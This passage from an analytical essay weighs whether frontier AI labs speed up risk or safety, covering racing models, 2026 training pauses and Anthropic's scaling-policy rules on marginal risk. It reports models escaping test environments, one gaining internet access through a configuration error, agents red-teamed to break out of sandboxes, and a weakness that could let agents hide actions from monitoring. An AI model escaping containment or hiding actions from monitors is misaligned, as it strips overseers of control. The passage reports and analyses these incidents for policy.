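> dC/dt = kC²

and capabilities become infinite after 1/(kC) years. A 5% advance now shortens the remaining time by about 4.8%. That is nearly six months if there are ten years left, but only about 17 days if there is one. The essay's claim is therefore wrong for the curve it drew, and could be right if AI comes to do much of its own research. In that case the founders' papers on scaling, published years before anyone was automating AI research, may have cost more time than a similar advance would today.

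The commenter who raised hyperbolic growth also said that using up an overhang would be clearly good only if somebody was almost certain to use it up anyway and doing so early brought in no extra money or ideas. The release of ChatGPT seems to have met the first condition but not the second. Christiano thought it had such an impact because people had badly underestimated language models, and that the release of GPT-4 would probably have corrected them anyway. According to the overhang argument, Anthropic let that misunderstanding grow by keeping Claude private. But ChatGPT also brought in new money and changed Google's plans. A later release would presumably have delayed the same rush, as critics of the overhang argument wanted.

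### What close rivals can and can't show

Displacement should be easier to judge now that several companies have very similar models. Epoch counts 17 models that led its index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The gains from one leading model to the next have become smaller but more frequent (The Decoder, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, 2026).

The seven-week figure is for individual models, not companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the company led for more than six months in total.

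Rivals do catch up quickly, though. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and it scored 161.3 on Epoch AI's index. Forty-seven days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. In separate analyses, Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

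These lags may understate how far a developer brings capabilities forward, because the developer may be the reason its rivals catch up quickly. If a rival matches a new model after seven weeks, it might have taken longer without the developer, in which case the developer brought that level of capability forward by more than seven weeks.

Suppose a developer releases a model on 10 April and a rival matches it on 1 June. If the rival would have finished then anyway, the developer brought the capability forward by about seven weeks. If the rival had planned to finish on 1 December but sped up after seeing the release and losing customers, the developer brought the capability forward by nearly eight months. Epoch's index would show the same lag of about seven weeks in both cases. We should therefore expect close rivals both if displacement is high and if the race effect is strong.

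The same model can have both a displacement effect and a race effect. A company that matches a rival in 47 days had probably started training its own model before the rival's release, so much of the rival's work on its model was likely displaced. The release could still have led the company to cut its testing short or order more chips for its next model. Displacement would then be high for the current generation, and the race effect would appear in the next one.

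### The pauses of 2026

If we could stop one frontier developer and watch the others, we could see whether they made up for the lost work or slowed down too. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic came close to running this experiment by accident. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company had stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

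OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

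Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted access. Customers waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore buy a rival's model instead. This fits the claim that others will supply frontier models if one company holds back.

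But Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 before OpenAI's second pause began, so its launch can't have been a response to the pause. OpenAI also stayed in the market during these months. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run.

There was also no unaffected company to compare OpenAI with. Anthropic paused some training that summer because of its own security incidents, and Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. If rivals had slowed down, they might have been following OpenAI's example or dealing with similar problems of their own. OpenAI announced its August pause only after the pause had started, so rivals had little chance to respond while it lasted. Any that expected OpenAI to resume within weeks had no reason to slow down.

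The pauses were probably too short to reveal much anyway. Suppose OpenAI accounts for a third of the field's capabilities progress and stops completely for 11 days. The field loses about 3.7 days of progress if nobody replaces any of OpenAI's work, and about 0.7 days if rivals replace 80% of it. No index of AI capabilities could detect a difference of three days.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of competition for customers, because the model could stay shelved for longer than 11 days. The decision resembles Anthropic's about Claude in 2022, except that anyone following the news knew within days that the model existed and why OpenAI was holding it back. Shelving it could therefore limit the commercial pressure on rivals but couldn't hide what OpenAI had achieved.

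OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it first had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on, and Brotli's developers have since released updated versions. The pause therefore produced some safety work that helps people outside OpenAI, though its effect on rivals' capabilities is harder to establish.

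The repairs inside OpenAI are harder to check. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found there earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

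## When every developer makes the same argument

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic was founded on the idea that if it built AI carefully and other developers copied its safety methods, the overall risk from AI could be lower than if the company didn't exist. OpenAI or Google DeepMind could say the same about itself. Each could be right, and the field could still be worse off than if none of them existed.

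### Three labs and one extra hundred

Suppose that without labs X, Y and Z the field makes 10 units of safety progress and 100 of capabilities progress a year. Any one of the three is enough to add another 100 units of capabilities, and the other two add no more. Each lab also does 2 units of safety work that nobody else would do. These numbers are illustrative. The last two columns use the earlier assumption that AI becomes dangerous after 500 units of capabilities progress.

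| Labs at work | Safety / capabilities | Ratio | Years to reach 500 | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 100 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 50 |
| Any one | 12 / 200 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Any two | 14 / 200 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 35 |
| All three | 16 / 200 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 40 |

Each of labs X, Y and Z can truthfully say that the field's ratio is 0.08 with it and would be 0.07 without it. Their claims add up to an improvement of 0.03, yet together the three labs have lowered the ratio from 0.10 to 0.08 and halved the time before AI becomes dangerous.

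The labs' claims can't be added together because each lab uses a different baseline. Labs X, Y and Z each assume that the other two will carry on, and each treats this as the reason its own capabilities work does no harm.

When the first lab opened, it couldn't have argued that the field would be worse without it, because it had lowered the ratio from 0.10 to 0.06. The opening of a second lab made that claim true, although the first lab's own work hadn't changed.

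Leaving is also difficult. If one lab closes, the ratio falls to 0.07, and if two close, it falls to 0.06. It returns to 0.10 only if all three close. An agreement to close therefore has to include everyone who could supply the extra 100 units. If a fourth lab abroad could supply them and did no safety work, closing the other three would leave the field at 10/200, or 0.05, which is worse than any row in the table.

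This can happen even if the labs aren't perfect substitutes. X's claim still holds as long as closing X would cut the field's capabilities progress by less than 25 units, because 14/175 is exactly 0.08. So X can be responsible for nearly a quarter of the extra 100 units and still raise the ratio.

As with Lab A, a safety-only version of X would be at least as good for the field if X could do the same safety work without its own frontier models. The field would stay at 16/200. If X's engineers then produced 4 more units of safety, the ratio would return to 0.10.

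### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. Jonathan Glover discussed overdetermination as an excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his cases, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the research is bad but says, correctly, that someone equally capable would otherwise take the job.

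Glover's best-known example is about harm to which many people each contribute a tiny amount. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so no villager can notice what any single bandit did, but every villager goes hungry. Glover argued that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

That answer doesn't transfer easily to the three labs. A bandit who stays at home saves the village a hundred beans, but a lab that stays out doesn't change the field's capabilities at all. Glover treated all-or-nothing cases differently. He thought somebody whose act really changes nothing should look at its side effects, such as its influence on other people. For a lab, those would include the race effect and safety spillover.

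Derek Parfit dealt with overdetermination more directly in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither gunman makes a difference, since the other shot would have killed the victim anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody did wrong. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

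He also needed a rule for who is in the set, or he could have blamed the killing on the two gunmen and a passer-by. He chose the smallest set of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In the lab example, that set is X, Y and Z, because the field would still have reached 200 if only one or two of them had stayed out. A university group that never trained a large model isn't in the set.

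This shows who caused the fall from 0.10 to 0.08, but not what X should do if Y and Z are going to carry on. When a line of cars is going too fast in fog, the drivers together are doing something dangerous, but a driver who brakes alone may cause a crash. X may be right to stay open for the same reason. X would find it much harder to justify refusing to discuss a speed limit for all three developers.

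### Sharing out the blame

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result in 1953. Imagine that the participants join one at a time, and record how much each adds on arrival. The Shapley value is a participant's average contribution over every possible order of joining. If v(S) is what a group S achieves and there are n participants, participant i gets

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

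where the sum covers every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of participants in it.

Three labs can join in six orders. X comes first in two of them and adds 100 units of capabilities each time. In the other four, another lab has already added those 100 units, so X adds nothing. X's share is the average, (100 + 100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6, or 33.3 units, and Y and Z have the same share. Each lab adds 2 units of safety whatever the order, so its ratio of safety to capabilities is 2 / 33.3, or 0.06. This is below the field's original 0.10, so each lab fails the break-even test that it passed when judged by what would change if it alone left.

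Applying the method to the ratio itself leads to the same conclusion. The first lab to join lowers the ratio by 0.04 and the next two raise it by 0.01 each, so each lab's share is the average change, about −0.007. The three shares add up to the actual fall of 0.02.

But the Shapley value depends on who counts as a participant. Suppose all this work needs chips from one manufacturer, and we count that manufacturer as a participant. A lab now adds 100 units of capabilities only if the manufacturer joins first and the lab joins second, which happens in two of the 24 possible orders. Each lab's share of capabilities falls to 8.3 units, and the manufacturer gets 75. Each lab's share of safety also falls, from 2 units to 1, but its ratio of safety to capabilities is now 0.12, so the lab passes. The mathematics doesn't determine whether to include the manufacturer, the investors or the customers.

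Knowing someone's fair share of the blame also isn't enough to decide how they should act. Parfit made this point about shares of credit. Four people on a platform can lift a hundred miners out of a flooding shaft. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself while a fifth person takes your place on the platform. If the four share the credit equally, you are credited with saving 25 people if you join them and only ten if you leave. But if you leave, 110 people live instead of 100. For the same reason, closing X wouldn't reduce the field's capabilities by 33.3 units, even if 33.3 is the right measure of its responsibility.

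The Shapley value also multiplies the problem of the unobservable baseline, since the calculation needs an outcome for every combination of labs.

### A race that punishes caution

So far, we have assumed that the labs don't affect each other's safety work. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models what happens when teams can cut safety to get ahead. Each of n teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and is zero if the teams don't care who wins.

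Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and that all the others choose s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by about d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, since it gets s instead of (1 − e)s. But it also gives up d of safety in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so

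> s = μ / (ne)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity means less safety. If skill varies a lot (μ is large), cutting corners is less likely to change the winner, so the teams are more careful.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team has to choose a level below s − Δ to win. It prefers that to losing if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without risking losing the race, and this limit is very low when the race is close.

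Here is what these formulas give when μ is 1 and e is 0.5.

| Teams | Safety level if nobody knows anyone's skill | Highest average safety level if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The second column of results shows, surprisingly, that teams take more risks on average when they can see how close their rivals are, because a team with a narrow lead could lose it by taking precautions.

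This weakens the argument that each of the three labs made. If X and Y each cut their safety work by 1 unit because lab Z arrived, Z's 2 units only replace what they cut. If they cut more, Z's claim to have raised the ratio is false.

It is debatable how far the model applies to real developers. It has one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, whereas several companies now have similar AI systems and any of them could lose control of one. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down and never attracts customers. The teams choose only once and can't negotiate or inspect each other's precautions. The information that makes disaster more likely in the model is about the teams' skill. The model gives no reason to hide a team's precautions from rivals, and an agreement to slow down would depend on rivals being able to see them.

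### The letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which similarly says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

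Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that, by default, it is in the interest of individual companies and countries to accelerate as hard as they can, even if humanity would be better off going slower. The Indian Express quotes his comment in *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*.

The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown, but they didn't ask for one immediately or promise to slow their own work. That helped bring in people who disagreed about whether anyone should use the option. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government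 got involved.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave polite replies that committed them to little. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately respond.

Both companies had already made their positions conditional in June. Anthropic supported a pause if several well-resourced labs near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI held that no single lab or company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the three-lab example, "we will stop if everyone else does" is a sensible promise because only a joint stop restores the ratio. But all three labs can make that promise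 and continue indefinitely, each waiting for the other two, unless somebody sets a date and can check who has stopped.

### What Pachocki and Amodei offered in September

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, also quotes him as saying that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defensive systems. Kahn calls this circular. Every lab can make the same argument about its own models, and if they all act on it, the danger they want to defend against arrives sooner.

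OpenAI's own figures show that slowing one part of AI development can shift work to other parts. In August, OpenAI moved GPT-6 Astra into more secure computing environments, and the following week the chips allotted to models of that class fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the difference, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The restriction may have made Astra safer, but it hardly reduced total computing. This happened inside a company that wanted the restriction to work, and rivals have more reason than OpenAI did to fill such a gap.

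Six days later, Amodei (2026) published his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own. The first was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check Anthropic's safety practices and report incidents. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei thought some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

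The order of his steps suits the problem, because a lab is unlikely to slow down in exchange for a rival's promise that it can't check, and evaluators could do the checking. They also take no time away from a developer's training, which may be why others copied this step. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but its developer can still use it to build the next one.

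Critics distrusted the proposal because of its source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked why the industry should police itself. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. That arrangement would suit whichever developer is ahead, and those behind have an obvious reason to refuse it. But a leader that expected to lose its position would probably never offer it.

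Governments were less receptive than rivals. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. If either country's developers could supply the missing capabilities alone, an agreement limited to the other country would fail for the same reason that closing two of three labs would.

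### A common limit, and a delay

In November, Pachocki made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested that developers agree on a level of capability and not cross it until they reach a stated safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring models' written reasoning. Such a limit would apply to all three labs in the example, so none could excuse its own work by pointing to the others.

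He wanted to base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text it hasn't seen. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones.

OpenAI published these figures without waiting for other developers to do the same. Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more important. In the racing model, that kind of openness about progress makes everyone less careful. Whether he is right depends on whether rivals use the figures to agree on a limit or to judge how fast they must develop their own systems to keep up.

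The measure is seriously flawed because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. The first divides the passage into 150 tokens and averages 0.80 per token. The second divides it into 180 and averages 0.67, so it crosses a limit of 0.70 without being any more capable. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would also have to use the same test text, and OpenAI's figures come from a sample of its own internal code.

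Another problem is that perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. A limit on perplexity alone would not have restricted any of that progress. Pachocki does say the limits should also use other measurements.

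Rosario (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki named no first limit or starting date. No other company had agreed to it at the time of publication.

Anthropic then went further than inviting evaluators by delaying its next model. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend it if safety and security weren't good enough by then. He said the delay was not a response to any particular incident, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and that smaller research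 projects were continuing.

The company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The transfers may matter more than the delay. If rivals fill the gap, six weeks without pretraining changes the field's capabilities very little, but extra safety work raises the field's ratio of safety to capabilities whatever rivals do.

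One of the new measures shows fairly precisely how far Anthropic would go alone. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will try going 14 days without using that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter of that, and the difference is a rough guide to how much he thinks a company can give up while its competitors don't.

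Amodei also acknowledged the conflict in Anthropic's strategy. A leading company has more influence over others' safety practices, he wrote, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into both a race towards superintelligence and a race towards better safety practices, and that this isn't worth it if even the best practices are inadequate. Amodei says that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, but this answers only part of the objection. A record of good practices can show that the safety race is real, but not that its benefits outweigh the harm of the race towards superintelligence.

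The earlier promises have had mixed results. Six METR researchers have had access similar to that of Anthropic employees since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi thinks the labs are giving evaluators less than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Companies also kept announcing stronger models after the September essay. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay. OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn weren't part of any agreement with rivals.

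In his second essay, Amodei asks for a law that would let authorities block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards don't match their capabilities. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, whose leaders have called for AI legislation, take control of both houses of Congress in January. Trump could still veto a bill. If one became law, American developers could no longer cite each other as the reason to keep going, though they could still cite China.

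## Field-level reasoning in company safety policies

A frontier developer's safety policy sets out what the company must do before it trains or releases a model that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies address risk and set no target for the ratio of safety to capabilities research. But writing such a policy involves the same choice between judging a company by its own conduct and judging it by its effect on the field. The policy can limit the danger from the company's own models, or the danger those models add to a world where rivals are building similar ones.

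Absolute risk is the risk a developer's systems pose, whatever other developers do. In a marginal risk analysis, a developer argues that its systems add relatively little to the risk that others' systems pose anyway. Suppose a company finds that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it can't reliably prevent this. A rule about absolute risk requires the company to withhold the model, but a rule about marginal risk may allow a release if a rival already sells a model that gives the same help.

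### From Anthropic's own risk to the industry's

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, mostly addressed absolute risk. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic had to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy made one narrow exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions if AI would help with the defence, but only in consultation with governments.

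Version 2 (October 2024) kept the main promise but widened the exception, which no longer required a rogue state. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with the main promise, a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

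Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the field-level view the basis of the policy. The company wrote that from society's point of view "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

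The company now lists the safeguards it plans to have whatever anyone else does, and separately lists what it thinks the whole industry needs. It says it can't commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

For near-term dangers, the industry list and Anthropic's own list are much the same. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for stopping people with basic scientific training from making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The lists differ more for stronger models. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, the industry list would probably require security good enough to keep well-resourced attackers from stealing it. Anthropic's own list extends its existing protections to more uses and adds policy advice for governments. For models that can automate AI research, the industry list requires a strong argument that even malicious insiders,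 up to the chief executive, couldn't use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans ambitious security research and detailed logs of its development work, but offers no guarantee.

Anthropic describes its earlier policy as limiting absolute risk "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. That fits the policy's main promise but leaves out an exception in version 2, which already let a rival's carelessness lower Anthropic's requirements. The bigger change in version 3.0 is that Anthropic may now continue by default, except in situations where it has promised to delay. Previously, it had to pause unless it could show that a rival had created an exceptional situation.

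Anthropic also argued that some of the safeguards it would need later might be impossible for one company to implement. It cited the research organisation RAND, which says that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

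Still, a company's inability to make AI safe alone doesn't by itself justify continuing. Under the 2023 policy, a company that couldn't build the safeguards had to stop. To justify continuing, Anthropic also has to argue that the world would be less safe if it alone stopped. This depends on how much of its work rivals would replace and how much of its safety research needs frontier models, and the evidence on both is mixed.

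### How much risk one company adds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its systems are "relatively lower" given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". That argument works for some kinds of danger but not others.

Suppose that Anthropic's models, taken alone, pose a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, and other companies' models pose 5%. These numbers are illustrative.

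| Kind of danger | Total risk with Anthropic | Total risk without Anthropic | Added by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, where 90% of Anthropic's share would move to rivals' models | 5.1% | 5.0% | 0.1 points |
| Loss of control, independent of rivals | 5.95% | 5.0% | 0.95 points |
| Loss of control, where rivals would pose only 4% if Anthropic weren't competing | 5.95% | 4.0% | 1.95 points |

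An attacker who can't get help from Claude may get it from a rival's model, in which case withholding Claude prevents little harm. But if Anthropic loses control of one of its models, that doesn't make a similar accident at OpenAI less likely. The two companies' risks of losing control nearly add up, so Anthropic's marginal risk (the risk it adds to what other developers already pose) is almost as high as its absolute risk. A marginal risk analysis is therefore much more persuasive for weapons misuse than for misaligned AI.

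The bottom row shows why the word "unavoidably" matters. The race effect applies to risk as well as capabilities, so if rivals take more risks because Anthropic is competing with them, part of their risk belongs in Anthropic's total.

"Relatively lower" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Anthropic adds few percentage points to the total risk, or that it accounts for a small share of that total. If other companies' risk rose from 5% to 20%, the points Anthropic adds in the middle row would fall only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.80, but its 1% would shrink from about a sixth of the combined figure to about a twentieth. If the phrase means share, the argument for carrying on gets stronger as other companies become more dangerous.

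### What Anthropic has to disclose

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it believes its marginal contribution is limited. Anthropic must make these disclosures even though absolute risk no longer always determines what the company may do.

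Extra rules apply if Anthropic decides that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. The report must then cover four matters:

- how its present and future capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy
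- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the report needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission. The policy doesn't define "major role", and a marginal-risk argument could be important enough to require the four disclosures but not the extra approval.

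The four matters leave out how rivals would respond to Anthropic's decision. A report could compare everyone's models and safeguards in detail and list the benefits of being at the frontier, yet include no estimate of whether the next release would make competitors move faster. An evaluator of Anthropic's effect on the field would need that estimate most, and Anthropic's own staff are well placed to make it.

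At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full report, and any employee can report a breach of the policy anonymously. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer could notice if one of the four analyses was missing, but the review doesn't cover the quality of the analyses.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues about misaligned models in absolute terms. The argument has eight claims, among them that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. None of the eight mentions a competitor, so the argument would be equally sound or unsound if Anthropic were the only AI company. One would expect this, because considering marginal risk helps least with this kind of danger. The claims don't cover weapons or automated AI research, where a comparison with rivals would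 be more tempting.

### When rivals' conduct obliges Anthropic to wait

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, in line with the industry list | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
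| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

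The table omits the most worrying situation, in which Anthropic and a careless rival both have highly capable models. Anthropic then has no lead, and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures, so nothing in the appendix obliges it to wait. It would presumably use a marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead, with the disclosures and approvals that requires.

Anthropic has no duty to wait if even one competitor is careless. Suppose there are five relevant competitors and each has a 90% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five can do so is only 59%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, which could be impossible to get if one is secretive. In both situations that require a delay, Anthropic is free to go ahead if it is uncertain about its competitors.

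Suppose Anthropic is holding back a model under its promise about having a lead, because it can't yet show that the risk is contained. If a rival catches up, the promise no longer requires Anthropic to hold the model back, even though the model is as dangerous as before. This makes no sense by the firm-level standard. It makes sense on the field-level view if waiting longer would only let the rival get ahead, though two dangerous models are usually worse than one.

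The appendix sets only a minimum. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. In version 3.4, the company goes a little further and says it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The promises to delay apply only once a model is highly capable. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress is at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible main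 cause.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Version 3.4 also clarifies that the threshold refers to actual acceleration, so Anthropic wouldn't count it as crossed if AI tools made research much faster but a chip shortage slowed it by as much.

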